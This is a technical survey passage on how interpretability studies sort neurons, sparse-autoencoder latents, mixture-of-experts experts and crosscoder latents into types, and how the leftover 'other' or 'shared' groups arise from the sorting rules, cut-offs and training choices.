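Sun and colleagues explained less than half of the dense latents overall. They explained more in the last layer, where nullspace latents made up 40% of the dense latents and alphabet latents another 20%. At most about 40% were therefore unclassified there, provided that few latents belong to both classes, so some other layers must have had more than half unclassified. These shares also depend on cut-offs that Sun and colleagues chose partly for illustration. The 10% cut-off for "dense" splits a natural type, since only 21 of the last layer's 114 alphabet latents are above it.

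Those 21 latents are 20% of the dense ones, so about 105 of the 16,384 latents are dense. That tiny share of the dictionary greatly understates their importance. Each dense latent activates on at least a tenth of tokens, so about ten or more of them are active on an average token.

### Latents without a good label

Most latents are neither dead nor dense, but it can still be unclear what activates them. *Llama Scope* (2024) describes autoencoders for every layer of Llama-3.1-8B. GPT-4o rated each of 768 randomly chosen latents from 1 to 5 on how clear the pattern was in the 20 examples that activated it most strongly. About 10% got the lowest score, which means no discernible pattern. A manual check of some of the latents gave a similar result.

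Paulo and Belrose used a harder test. Using only a latent's label, a model had to judge which of 200 text sequences activated the latent. Half of them did, so guessing should score about 0.5. For autoencoders trained on one layer of Pythia 160M, the average score was 0.72, and a quarter of the labels scored below 0.62. The unlabelled group could therefore contain a tenth of the latents or a quarter of them, depending on how well a label has to predict activation.

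A convincing label is also limited evidence that a direction is meaningful. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, describes an experiment in which people looked for patterns in the sentences that most activated individual coordinates or random directions in BERT. They found patterns in 80% of the sets for coordinates and 82% of the sets for random directions, compared with 14% for randomly chosen sentences. Sentences near one another in BERT's activation space tend to be alike, so even a random direction can pick out sentences that share a pattern.

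The loss can also produce latents whose labels are accurate but incomplete. Suppose one latent represents "begins with S" and another represents the word "short". If both activate on "short", the sparsity penalty counts two activations. If the "short" latent's direction also includes "begins with S", the first latent can stay inactive, which halves the penalty without worsening the reconstruction. Researchers call this absorption, and the survey reports a case in Gemma 2 2B. A latent for words beginning with S did not activate on "short". Removing the "short" latent greatly weakened the model's preference for the correct first letter, while removing any other latent had little effect. The top examples of either latent would not reveal this.

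### The part of the activation that no latent captures

When researchers sort a layer's neurons, everything the layer computes belongs to some neuron, even if that neuron's label is "other". A sparse autoencoder's latents add up only to a reconstruction, *x̂*, of the layer's activation, *x*. The remainder, *x* − *x̂*, belongs to no latent, and some researchers call it "dark matter".

Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, studied this error in Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 models. For one layer of Gemma 2 9B, they fitted a curve to the share of variance that the autoencoder fails to explain:

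unexplained share = 0.186 + 2.708 × (number of latents)^−0.317

The curve gives about 31% for 16,384 latents and 22% for a million. If the trend continues beyond the sizes that anyone measured, the percentage never falls below 18.6%.

To find out what the error contains, Engels and colleagues tried to predict it from the original activation with a linear regression. If an autoencoder has missed some ordinary features, these are still directions in *x*, so a linear map should recover much of what they contribute. On held-out activations, the regression explained between 15% and 72% of the variance in the error, depending on the autoencoder. The length of the error was even easier to predict (70% to 95%). Larger autoencoders also mostly had large errors on the same tokens as smaller ones, so the error isn't just random noise.

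The predictable part shrank as autoencoders grew. In the middle layers, the unpredictable part stayed about the same when the number of active latents was fixed, even as the total number of latents increased more than tenfold. Engels and colleagues concluded that the unpredictable part probably contains few features that a larger autoencoder would learn.

Other tests supported the division, but the differences were modest. New autoencoders trained on each part left 59% of the unpredictable part and 54% of the predictable part unexplained. Latents from the predictable part were about five percentage points easier to interpret. Restoring either part improved the model's predictions roughly in proportion to the part's size. A slower, more thorough way of choosing which latents to activate reduced the total error slightly but left the unpredictable part almost unchanged, so a poor choice of latents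 is not the main cause of that part.

The unpredictable part has at least two possible explanations. The model may contain structure that a short sum of fixed directions can't express, such as a curve or something that is always active. The autoencoder may also add errors. The regression can't distinguish between these explanations. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* points out that even the predictable part may not consist of features people could interpret.

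Later work has mainly reduced the predictable part of the error. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) reports that when autoencoders for Gemma 2 9B were trained only on clinical text, their error was smaller than that of general-purpose autoencoders, and less of it was linearly predictable. This fits the idea that general-purpose autoencoders lack the capacity to represent specialised features. Goodfire, an interpretability company, has proposed replacing single directions with small subspaces, which can contain curved shapes. It reports that the subspaces explain the activations of vision models better, as one would expect if curved structure caused part of the error.

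### Latents that appear in only one training run

The random seed determines an autoencoder's starting weights. If latents were the model's true features, another seed should produce the same latents in a different order. Paulo and Belrose trained two autoencoders with different seeds on the same layer of Pythia 160M, each with 32,768 latents, using the same data in the same order. They then paired the latents across the two autoencoders to maximize average similarity. They counted a latent as shared if matching by encoder weights and matching by decoder weights gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 both times.

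Paulo and Belrose compared sparse autoencoders trained on the same model and data with different random seeds. Two autoencoders trained on Pythia shared only 42% of their latents. For autoencoders with about 131,000 latents on Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30%. With nine Pythia autoencoders, about 35% of the latents in any one still had no match in the other eight.

Frequent latents and latents with good labels tended to recur more, but a good label did not guarantee recurrence. One latent, whose label scored 0.87, responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. The latent paired with it in the other autoencoder was almost unrelated (a cosine of 0.10) and seemed to respond to characters inside longer words.

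Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 autoencoders on a layer of GPT-2. They called a latent stable if it recurred in at least 95% of the other runs and unstable if it recurred in at most 5%. With the TopK design, 52% of latents were stable, 10% were unstable and 38% were in between. With an older ReLU design, 81% were stable and only 0.3% were unstable, but the autoencoder explained 83% of the variance, compared with 89% for TopK. These figures aren't directly comparable with Paulo and Belrose's, because the models differ and Gerasimov and colleagues compared only the decoder weights.

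Longer training reduced the share of unstable latents until it levelled off at about 8%. Removing unstable latents damaged the model's predictions much less than removing stable ones, even when Gerasimov and colleagues removed four times as many unstable latents. The unstable latents' labels more often described word fragments or punctuation.

As a group, though, unstable latents span nearly the same directions in every run, so they are not just noise. In an artificial dataset with known features, Gerasimov and colleagues placed 20 features in a single plane and 80 in general positions. The 80 recurred almost every time, while the 20 had only about a 25% chance of recurring. The autoencoders still recovered the plane, but many sets of axes can describe the same plane, and each seed can lead to a different set.

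If the only example of a type is one unstable latent, which doesn't recur when the autoencoder is trained with a different seed, the type may describe one training run rather than the model. The seed can also change how many latents a type contains and which latents fall into the leftover group. Researchers can check whether a type recurs in several runs, and name the shared subspace when its individual latents don't recur. A high label score isn't enough to show that a latent is stable. Autoencoders that Gerasimov and colleagues trained on a GPT-2 with random weights also produced latents with high label scores, but few of those latents were stable.

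### Whether the leftover group shrank or moved

The measurements show that the leftover group moved, but they don't show that it shrank. About 90% of the sampled Llama Scope latents had some recognisable pattern, while only 0.3% of GPT-2 XL's neurons had descriptions that scored at least 0.8. This difference doesn't settle the question, because the models, explainers and scores were all different. The Llama figure also leaves out the reconstruction error, which neurons don't have.

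An error of 22% of the variance may correspond to a larger or smaller share of the model's function. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* describes an experiment that split a model's activation pattern for a concept into a small part, chosen for its influence on the words that follow, and a remainder. The small part typically held 6% to 7% of the variance. Swapping in another concept's small part put that concept among the model's top five answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% when the remainder was swapped instead.

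Tracing how information reaches the model's output gives a more direct measure. The survey reports figures for transcoders, which are related to autoencoders but imitate a layer's computation instead of rebuilding its activations. When each layer of an 18-layer model had its own transcoder, 63% of the influence on the output, weighted by the strength of each path, passed through the error, which is the part that no latent describes. A version that spans several layers, with the same total number of latents, reduced this to 39%.

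## When the group is renamed "general" or "shared"

Calling units "other" or "uncategorised" implies nothing about what they do. Some studies instead call units that show no specialisation "general" or "shared", which suggests that they serve many tasks or languages. That may be true, but failing every test of specialisation doesn't establish it. In the invented layer, a neuron that fires at random has a ratio of about 1 for numerals, French and punctuation, and so does a neuron that does something the model needs on every token. Telling them apart requires a different test, such as whether removing the neuron worsens performance on many different tasks.

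### Neurons that are active in several languages

Wang, Haddow and colleagues (2024), in *Sharing Matters*, sorted the neurons of multilingual language models by the languages in which they activate. They ran translations of the same question through a model and recorded whether each neuron's activation on the last token was above zero. For each question, every neuron gets one of four types:

- **All-shared:** active in every language.
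- **Non-activated:** active in no language.
- **Specific:** active in exactly one language.
- **Partial-shared:** all the remaining neurons.

Partial-shared neurons are defined as all the neurons in the layer minus the other three types. This makes them the leftover group of an exhaustive scheme. The group contains every neuron that is active in at least two languages but not in all of them.

Suppose that neurons have no function at all, and that each one is active in each language with a probability of one half, like a coin toss. With *n* languages there are 2ⁿ equally likely patterns. One of them is "active everywhere", one is "active nowhere", and *n* of them have a single active language. The rest are partial-shared:

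partial-shared = 1 − (*n* + 2) / 2ⁿ

| Languages | All-shared | Non-activated | Specific | Partial-shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25% | 25% | 50% | 0% |
| 3 | 12.5% | 12.5% | 37.5% | 37.5% |
| 5 | 3% | 3% | 16% | 78% |
| 7 | 0.8% | 0.8% | 5% | 93% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 0.1% | 1% | 99% |

With ten languages, practically all of these useless neurons count as "partial-shared".

Wang and colleagues tried sets of three, five, seven and nine languages and found that the partial-shared group grew noticeably as they added languages. They took this as a sign that "more languages encourage greater neuron sharing". But the definition alone would produce the growth. If the questions stay the same, a neuron that is active in two languages and inactive in a third stays in the group no matter how many languages are added. New languages can only bring in neurons that used to be specific or all-shared.

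#### The measured shares

The main model was BLOOMZ-7B, and one of the tasks was XNLI, in which the model judges whether one statement follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. On this task, 76.7% of the neurons were non-activated, 10.3% partial-shared, 9.9% all-shared and 3.1% specific. If a coin toss had decided whether each neuron activated in each of the nine languages tested, 98% of the neurons would have been partial-shared.

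The coin-toss figure doesn't suit BLOOMZ, though, because its neurons are active much less than half the time. The four shares imply that the average neuron was active in between 12% and 19% of the languages. If every neuron were active at random 15% of the time, about 40% would be partial-shared, 37% specific, 23% non-activated and almost none all-shared. BLOOMZ has far fewer neurons that are active in only some languages, and far more that are active in all or none. Translations of a question therefore tend to activate the same neurons. The evidence for sharing is the large all-shared group, and a larger partial-shared group would have weakened it.

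Some of the all-shared neurons may be active most of the time. A neuron that activates on 95% of inputs, whatever they contain, would be active in all nine translations of a question 63% of the time. Researchers could estimate how many such neurons there are by using a different question for each language, such as the English version of one and the German version of another. Neurons that are still active for all nine questions are not responding to a shared meaning.

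Each type also describes a neuron's response to a single question, whereas LAPE gives a neuron one label for all text. Almost no neuron kept its type across a whole test set, so BLOOMZ has no fixed list of "all-shared neurons". This is a strict test, though. One set had 348 questions about capital cities, and a neuron with a 99% chance of keeping its type on each question would have only a 3% chance of keeping it on all 348.

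Related languages did not share more neurons than unrelated ones. In the upper layers, German had about as many partial-shared neurons in common with Chinese as with French. If these neurons mostly handled grammar or vocabulary that some languages have in common, German should have shared many more of them with French than with Chinese.

#### What happened when the neurons were off

Wang and colleagues then set the neurons of each type to zero and measured accuracy on XNLI again, in BLOOMZ and in Llama 2 7B Chat. Averaged over the nine languages, the results were:

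| Neurons set to zero | Share of BLOOMZ | Accuracy | Share of Llama 2 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 46.7% | 0% | 48.0% |
| All-shared | 9.9% | 9.3% | 22.4% | 5.2% |
| Partial-shared | 10.3% | 46.2% | 17.5% | 48.9% |
| Specific | 3.1% | 46.4% | 4.8% | 48.0% |
| Non-activated | 76.7% | 31.4% | 55.4% | 13.2% |
| Random | 15% | 46.3% | 15% | 45.3% |
| Random | 75% | 32.3% | 55% | 27.0% |

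On this task, the partial-shared neurons hardly matter. Llama 2 did slightly better without them, while removing a similar number of random neurons lowered its score by almost three percentage points. The random sets include some all-shared neurons, which probably explains the loss. Results on a second task, in which the model answered questions using new information in the prompt, weakly suggest that the partial-shared neurons have a function. Removing them lowered BLOOMZ's accuracy in English from 96.2% to 90.2%, while removing a random 15% of neurons lowered it to 94.8%.

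The all-shared neurons clearly matter, but it's less clear why. Guessing among XNLI's three answers would score about 33%, so a model that scores 5% or 9% has presumably stopped giving valid answers. The neurons could be needed for reasoning in any language, or for producing sensible text at all.

The comparison with random neurons also exaggerates how special all-shared neurons are. All-shared neurons tend to have larger effects. On the second task, single all-shared neurons changed the score of the correct English answer by −0.94 to 1.85, compared with −0.16 to 0.22 for partial-shared ones. All-shared neurons are also active by definition, so setting an equal number of random neurons to zero removes much less activity. A fairer control would be random neurons with the same total activity.

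Non-activated neurons could still be active before the last token, which helps explain the result for them. Wang and colleagues classified them by the last token alone, and fewer than 0.8% stayed inactive on every token of a question.

### Neurons that every language needs

Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *The Emergence of Abstract Thought in Large Language Models Beyond Any Language*, gave "shared" a definition that an idle neuron cannot meet. They count each row or column of a weight matrix as a neuron. A neuron *N* passes for a language if, for the sentences *x* in that language,

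‖output(*x*) − output without *N*(*x*)‖ ≥ σ

where the output is the model's final list of numbers and σ is a cut-off. They used 1,000 sentences per language. A neuron is shared if it passes for all six languages in the study: English, Chinese, Thai, Swahili, French and German.

Chance produces almost no shared neurons under this rule. About 0.6% of a typical model's neurons pass for any given language, and roughly half of those are shared. If passing for one language were independent of passing for another, the proportion passing for all six would be 0.006⁶, or about five in a hundred trillion. Adding languages to the study makes the shared group smaller, not larger.

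The scheme still has a leftover group, but it now consists of the specialist neurons. Chen and colleagues describe "exclusive" neurons as active for only one language, but their formula subtracts the shared neurons from all those that pass the test for a language. A neuron that matters in five of the six languages therefore counts as "exclusive" to each of the five.

One study measured the ratio of shared neurons to the average number of exclusive neurons per language in 20 models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. Within a family, newer models of similar size had higher ratios. For example, the ratio rose from Qwen1.5-7B to Qwen2-7B to Qwen2.5-7B. It also tracked the models' scores on multilingual tests, with an average correlation of 0.92 within these groups of similar-sized models, though a group of three models can easily show a correlation that high by chance. The rise is probably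 real, but it may not mean that single-language neurons are disappearing, because the ratio also rises when a neuron that mattered in five languages comes to matter in the sixth.

Disabling either the shared or the exclusive neurons raised the model's perplexity (a measure of how badly it predicts text) in every language, while disabling an equal number of random neurons made little difference. In older models, such as LLaMA-1-7B and the Qwen1.5 series, a shared neuron mattered about as much as an exclusive one. In the Qwen2.5 series, disabling the shared neurons often raised perplexity by several orders of magnitude more than disabling the exclusive ones.

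That difference is smaller when measured in loss, because perplexity is the exponential of the model's average loss. If disabling one group raises perplexity from 10 to 100 and disabling another raises it from 10 to 100,000, the second increase is about 1,100 times as large in perplexity but only four times as large in loss (9.2 compared with 2.3).

These results are good evidence that the shared neurons are general in the sense of being needed in all six languages. Chen and colleagues also suggest that these neurons support abstract thought. The test can't show this, because a neuron that keeps later layers' inputs within a normal range would also be needed in every language.

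They also trained some neurons further while leaving the rest of the model unchanged. In Llama-3.1-8B, training the exclusive neurons on general text raised accuracy on maths problems in five languages by an average of 4.0 percentage points, while training random neurons lowered it by 0.6. The neurons labelled exclusive are evidently useful, although many of them may not be exclusive to anything.

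### Broad and narrow experts

Many recent language models are mixtures of experts. In these models, some layers consist of separate sub-networks, called experts, and a router that chooses a few of them for each token. The layer's output is a weighted sum,

*y* = Σᵢ *g*ᵢ(*x*) *E*ᵢ(*x*)

where *E*ᵢ(*x*) is the output of expert *i* and *g*ᵢ(*x*) is the weight that the router gives it, which is zero for experts it does not choose. An expert that receives many kinds of input is easily taken for a generalist.

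Rokah, Veress and colleagues (2026), in *Mixture-of-Experts Models in Vision*, trained small image classifiers with eight experts each on CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 photographs in ten classes. One version combined all eight experts for every image, and another used two per image. In both, most experts became strongly associated with one or two classes, while one or two experts contributed to many classes. Rokah and colleagues liken these broad experts to the "shared" experts of large models.

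In the version that uses two experts per image, some experts may be broad simply because the others are narrow, whatever they compute. Ten classes with two experts each make 20 places. If six of the eight experts take two classes each, they fill 12, and the other two have to cover the remaining eight. Rokah and colleagues also penalised uneven use of the experts during training, which encourages the router to send images to an expert even if it has no speciality. They measured only where the router sent the images. Removing a broad expert and checking accuracy in each class would show whether all the classes depend on it.

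#### The case for narrow experts in language models

In *The Expert Strikes Back*, Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026) argue that language-model experts mostly perform narrow tasks, and are neither generalists nor specialists in broad subjects such as biology. One expert closes brackets in LaTeX, a typesetting language, and another continues chemical names after endings such as "-amine".

They used a version of the automated labelling procedure. For each expert, they found the 20 texts on which its weighted output, *g*ᵢ(*x*)*E*ᵢ(*x*), was largest at some token, and had Gemini 3 Flash write a one-sentence label. A second model then used the label to decide which of 20 new texts activated the expert; half of them did. Across selected layers of three models, most experts had an F1 score above 0.8. That is a good result, though answering "yes" every time would score 0.67.

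The labels also describe only a small part of what the experts do. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, the model with the best scores, the router chooses about 6% of a layer's experts for each token, so the average expert processes about 6% of all tokens. Those tokens come from a wide variety of text, but the label is based on only the 20 strongest examples. These can leave out the expert's other functions, just as a neuron's top examples can.

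Herbst and colleagues tested 30 experts from a smaller model, OLMoE, on sentences written to fit their labels. In "We need to address the elephant in the room", for instance, the expert should activate on the second "the" and make "room" more likely. In most cases, the expert was among the top eight contributors to the expected word in its layer. OLMoE's router chooses 8 of 64 experts per token, so being in the top eight shows little more than that the router chose the expert. But this happened far more often than the 12.5% expected by chance, so it is decent evidence for the labels. On sentences written for other experts, the router did not choose the expert 80% of the time. Chance would give 87.5%, so this result does not show that the experts are narrow.

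Herbst and colleagues also made a comparison that doesn't need labels. They divided the vocabulary into between 10 and 5,000 clusters of similar tokens and compared the tokens that each expert promotes with the average for its layer. They used the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 if the two distributions are identical and 1 if they don't overlap. In the late layers of OLMoE, the divergence was much higher with 5,000 clusters than with 10, which they interpret as a sign that the experts have narrow tasks. Some increase was to be expected, because splitting clusters into smaller ones can never lower the divergence, though this holds only approximately here because their clusters were not exact subdivisions of one another. The low divergence with 10 clusters is better evidence of narrow tasks, since an expert in a broad subject should differ from the average even with so few clusters.

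The most direct evidence that an expert is general would be that it promotes the same mix of tokens as its layer overall and that removing it harms performance on many kinds of text. Herbst and colleagues did not remove experts. They report that very few experts lacked a good label, but those few could be generalists, mixtures or experts that the procedure failed to describe.

#### Experts with no clean feature

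*Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts* (Chaudhari, Nuer and Thorstenson, 2025) studies a toy problem with a known right answer. Each input is a list of 100 numbers, one per feature, and most of them are zero. The model has ten experts, and the router sends each input to exactly one. That expert compresses the 100 numbers into 10 and then estimates the original 100 from them. An expert represents a feature cleanly if the feature's direction within the expert hardly overlaps with those of other features.

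Chaudhari and colleagues trained 100 of these models with each of two kinds of starting weights, which gave them 1,000 experts of each kind:

| Features represented cleanly | Experts, standard starting weights | Experts, router starts with assigned features |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 461 | 335 |
| 1 | 387 | 382 |
| 2 | 138 | 227 |
| 3 or more | 14 | 56 |

An expert counts as specialised if it represents some features cleanly and receives the inputs that contain them. By that standard, 461 of the 1,000 experts with standard starting weights have no speciality, and a reader could easily call them generalists.

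It would also be wrong, or at least unsupported. On average, the router used these 461 experts about as often as the others, but their features are in superposition. Each input goes to one of ten experts, so average use must be 10%. The experts with at least one clean feature account for slightly over half of the total, which leaves an average of about 10.5% of inputs for each of the 461.

Lacking a clean feature doesn't make an expert general. The router assigns each expert a separate region of the input space, so such an expert can still have a well-defined set of inputs that no other expert handles. It may specialize in a combination of features, which a count of single clean features would miss.

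The number of such experts also depends on choices that have nothing to do with their function. It fell from 461 to 335 when Chaudhari and colleagues initially assigned a set of features to each expert. In other runs, they made all features equally important to the training loss, and the experts then represented every feature in superposition. All of those experts would be in the top row of the table.

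### Latents that only seem to be unique to one model

A sorting rule can also make the opposite error by placing shared units among the specialists. This happens with crosscoders, sparse autoencoders trained on two models at once. Researchers use them to find what changed when a developer turned a base model, which only continues text, into a chat model.

A crosscoder latent has one activation, *f*, but a separate direction for each model, *d*_base and *d*_chat. It adds *f* times *d*_base to the reconstruction of the base model's activation and *f* times *d*_chat to the chat model's. If one direction is close to zero in length, the latent seems to be unique to the other model.

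Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, examined this rule on the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B. A latent counts as "chat-only" if its base direction is at most 20% as long as its chat direction, and as "shared" if the shorter direction is at least 80% as long as the longer one. Latents between these limits belong to no class. Minder and colleagues found that about two thirds of the 3,176 chat-only latents in an older type of crosscoder represented something that was also in the base model.

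#### Two ways to lose a shared latent

The older crosscoder has a penalty on activity that includes the lengths of both directions:

penalty = λ × Σ *f* × (‖*d*_base‖ + ‖*d*_chat‖)

This can cause two errors. Minder and colleagues call one of them **complete shrinkage**. It affects concepts that are present in both models but weaker in the base model. In a simplified case, suppose a latent has an activation of 1 and the concept has a strength of *s* in one of the models. Training chooses the length *d* of that model's direction to minimise

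(*s* − *d*)² + λ*d*

The best length is *s* − λ/2, or zero if *s* is less than λ/2. With λ = 1, a concept with a strength of 3 in the chat model gets a direction of length 2.5. If its strength in the base model is 0.4, the base direction has a length of zero, because any greater length would add more to the penalty than it would remove from the reconstruction error. The latent then looks unique to the chat model, and the base model's version of the concept becomes part of the reconstruction error.

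The other error is **latent decoupling**, in which two latents represent a concept that one shared latent could represent. Suppose a concept is equally strong in both models. A single shared latent with an activation of 3 and two directions of length 1 has a penalty of 3 × (1 + 1) = 6, leaving out λ. The crosscoder could also use one latent for the base model and another for the chat model, each with an activation of 3 and a single direction of length 1. The penalty is then 3 + 3 = 6 and the reconstruction is identical, so the training loss does not favor the shared latent.

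Splitting can even require one fewer latent. If the models use the concept in overlapping but different contexts, an accurate description needs three latents: one for the shared contexts and one for the contexts unique to each model. Two latents, one per model, achieve the same loss. Minder and colleagues found 109 pairs of a base-only and a chat-only latent with nearly the same direction (a cosine above 0.9). About 60% of the pairs mostly activated in different contexts, so in these cases the models do differ in when they use a concept, though not in whether they have it.

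#### The test and the correction

To detect both errors, Minder and colleagues took each chat-only latent's chat direction, calculated how much of it best reconstructs the base model's activations, and divided this by the corresponding amount for the chat model. A ratio near 0 means the latent really is unique to the chat model, and a ratio near 1 means both models have it equally. They also calculated the ratio separately for the reconstruction and for the reconstruction error. Decoupled latents have a high ratio in the reconstruction, where another latent represents the concept instead, and shrunken latents have a high ratio in the error.

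They corrected this by training the crosscoder with BatchTopK, which has no penalty on length and keeps only the strongest activations in each batch of text. This removes the pressure to shrink a weak direction to zero. It also discourages decoupling, because two active latents use up two of the limited places when one would be enough.

| Models compared | Older design: "unique" latents | Of these, false | BatchTopK: "unique" latents | Of these, false |
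|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, base and chat | 3,176 | 2,132 (67%) | 134 | 1 (1%) |
| Llama 3.1 8B, base and chat | 2,442 | 1,210 (50%) | 97 | 13 (13%) |
| Llama 3.2 1B, base and chat | 1,844 | 1,071 (58%) | 17 | 2 (12%) |
| Gemma 2 2B chat and a medical version | 246 | 235 (96%) | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen 1.5B reasoning model, before and after more training | 59 | 58 (98%) | 0 | 0 |

"Unique" here means unique to the model with more training, and a latent counts as false if its ratio is above 0.6. In the medical comparison, length alone identified no unique latents, but 13 latents had ratios below 0.2, so the zeros are not evidence that medical training changed nothing.

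A causal test supports the correction. Minder and colleagues added latents' chat directions to the base model's activations, ran the result through the rest of the chat model and measured how closely the predictions matched the real chat model's. They used lengths to rank 3,176 latents from each crosscoder by apparent uniqueness. With BatchTopK, the top half closed 50% of the gap to the chat model's predictions over the first few words of an answer, compared with 6% for the bottom half. With the older design, the top half did no better than the bottom half, so ranking by length did not identify the latents that mattered.

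#### Errors in the other direction

BatchTopK is also biased, in favor of shared latents. Minder and colleagues point out that it will select a shared latent that reduces the error by 0.6 in each model over a unique latent that reduces it by 1.0 in one model, because the shared latent's total is 1.2. Some real differences between the models may therefore be missing from the list. When they selected latents separately for each model, they got more chat-only latents, but also more decoupling.

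The bias matters more when the models have little in common. *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models* (2026) compares a mixture-of-experts model with a dense one and reports no clear division between shared latents and those unique to one model. It concludes that the standard training objective makes such models appear to share more than they do.

Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, dealt with this by reserving some latents for each model and giving them no direction in the other. On artificial data with 2,048 known concepts, 102 of them unique to one model, this design found more of the unique concepts than a standard crosscoder did. It usually also produced more false positives, including shared concepts that it labelled as unique. The number of reserved latents is fixed in advance, so the label "unique" on its own is weak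 evidence.

Jiralerspong and Bricken therefore used another test of whether a latent was unique to one model. They trained a linear map from one model's activations to the other's, used it to transfer the latent's direction, and strengthened that direction in both models. If the two models' answers changed in the same way, the latent was not unique. Reserved latents passed this test more often than the latents that looked most unique in a standard crosscoder. One reserved latent, in Qwen3-8B, controls how closely the model's answers follow the Chinese Communist Party's positions.

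*Understanding On-Policy Distillation* (2026) still sorts latents by length. It divides the length of a latent's direction in each model by the total across all the models, and counts a model as dominant if its share is above one half. With three models, a latent with shares of 40%, 35% and 25% has no dominant model. Calling it "shared" would again require testing what it does in each model.

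## How the group's size varies with architecture, scale and training data

If one model has 60% of its units in the leftover group and another has 80%, the models themselves may differ, or researchers may have measured them differently. A fair comparison uses the same sorting rule and cut-offs for both models, and the same text or images. It also needs figures for each layer, because some types occur mainly in early or late layers and models differ in depth.

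Comparing models also requires a chance baseline, which is the number of units that would pass the rule in a random model of the same width. If a neuron gets a type when the cosine between its input and output vectors is above 0.5 or below −0.5, about 4% of random neurons pass with 16-dimensional vectors, but practically none do with 4,096 dimensions. Without a baseline, the narrow model would look better understood because more of its neurons pass by chance.

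### Matching units to labelled concepts

Network Dissection was an early attempt to compare many image networks by a single rule. Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017), in *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, applied it to five designs: AlexNet, VGG, GoogLeNet (another name for InceptionV1), ResNet and DenseNet. Their concepts came from Broden, a collection of images with labels for 1,197 colours, textures, materials, parts, objects and scenes. For each unit, the method has four steps:

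1. Run all the images through the network and find the activation that the unit exceeds at only 0.5% of image positions.
2. In each image, mark the region *M* where the unit exceeds that level.
3. For each concept, compare *M* with the region *L* that has the concept's label, adding up the areas over the images: IoU = Σ|*M* ∩ *L*| / Σ|*M* ∪ *L*|
4. Give the unit its best-scoring concept, provided that the score is above 0.04.

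IoU, or intersection over union, is the area that lies in both regions divided by the area that lies in at least one. A score of 0.04 is easy to reach. If dogs fill 1,000 pixels and a unit marks 200 pixels, 50 of them on dogs, the score is 50 / (1,000 + 200 − 50), or 0.043. The unit counts as a dog detector even though three quarters of the pixels it marks are not on dogs.

The rule can also leave over a unit that responds only to one concept, if that concept is too widespread. A unit marks only 0.5% of all positions, so if the concept fills 20% of the image area, the unit's score can't be much above 0.5/20, or 0.025, and the unit would be left over.

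Zhou and colleagues also had people judge the units of an AlexNet, which has five convolutional layers. Some raters wrote short descriptions of the image patches that activated each unit most, and others decided whether the descriptions were valid.

| Layer | Units | Units without a valid description |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 96 | 39 (41%) |
| 2 | 256 | 130 (51%) |
| 3 | 384 | 137 (36%) |
| 4 | 384 | 126 (33%) |
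| 5 | 256 | 62 (24%) |

The automatic rule leaves many more units unmatched. MIT CSAIL, the laboratory behind the method, lists 99 of 256 fifth-layer units above the cut-off in an AlexNet trained on scenes, which leaves 61% below it. The two figures may come from different training runs, but Zhou and colleagues found that new random starting weights hardly changed the number of detectors. Most of the gap between 24% and 61% is therefore probably due to the rule. People can describe things that Broden has no label for. They can also see patterns in the examples for random directions, as they did with BERT, so 24% may be too low.

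### Rotated layers and chance matches

The fairest comparison in this work uses a single network, AlexNet, whose fifth layer produces 256 numbers at each image position, one per unit. Zhou and colleagues applied a random rotation, which replaces these numbers with 256 mixtures of all the units and loses no information. If *f*(*x*) is the layer's output, *g* the rest of the network and *Q* the rotation, the new layer outputs *r* = *Qf*(*x*), and *g*(*Q*ᵀ*r*) is exactly the network's original output.

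The rotated layer had 80% fewer distinct concepts among its units. In another test, Zhou and colleagues retrained the layers above rotated and unrotated versions of the layer on scene classification, and accuracy was nearly the same (51.7% and 51.9%). The rule, images, width and information were identical, so the difference in concepts must come from the choice of units. A layer can have a much larger leftover group without being any less useful to the network.

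The rotation also gives a rough idea of how many units match by chance. MIT CSAIL lists 49 of 384 fourth-layer units (13%) above the cut-off after what appears to be a full rotation, and 55 of 384 third-layer units (14%) in an AlexNet trained for only nine steps. So about one unit in seven seems to match some concept in a layer that has learned almost nothing. By about 300,000 steps, the third layer had 101 matched units (26%), less than twice as many as after nine steps.

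The choice of cut-off can change which of two partial rotations of the first layer has the larger leftover group. At a cut-off of 0.04, 10 of the 96 units pass when the layer is rotated one fifth of the way to a random basis, and 8 pass at three fifths, so the leftover group looks slightly larger in the more rotated layer. But the scores have no gap at 0.04, and a cut-off of 0.025 would give counts of 19 and 25, which reverses the order. Zhou and colleagues report that the ranking of whole networks stays the same at different cut-offs. This small reversal doesn't contradict that, but it shows that differences of a few units mean little.

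### Scenes, objects and self-supervision

AlexNet was also the basis for comparing training tasks. Some of the networks learned to classify scenes. Others were self-supervised, which means that the right answers came from the data and not from human labels. One learned to associate video frames with their sounds, for example, and two learned from how a view changes as the camera moves. MIT CSAIL's listings for the fifth layer give these counts:

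| Training | Matched units (of 256) | Left over | Distinct concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scenes, early in training | 88 | 66% | 29 |
| Scenes, later | 102 | 60% | 64 |
| Scenes, later still | 99 | 61% | 61 |
| Camera movement ("moving") | 60 | 77% | 16 |
| Sounds | 48 | 81% | 21 |
| Camera movement ("egomotion") | 37 | 86% | 13 |

Scene training produces a much larger share of units that match a concept than self-supervision does, even with the same layer, rule and images. In the egomotion network, 14% of units match a concept, which is no better than the rough chance level from the other layers. Bau, Zhou and colleagues concluded in *Network Dissection* that no self-supervised task came close to training on labelled objects or scenes.

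The concept list may explain part of this gap. Self-supervised networks mostly had texture detectors, and Broden has 47 textures but 584 objects, so a texture unit has fewer labels it could match. The training task also affects which units form. Zhou and colleagues point out that a network trained to colour greyscale photographs had almost no colour detectors because it never received colour as input.

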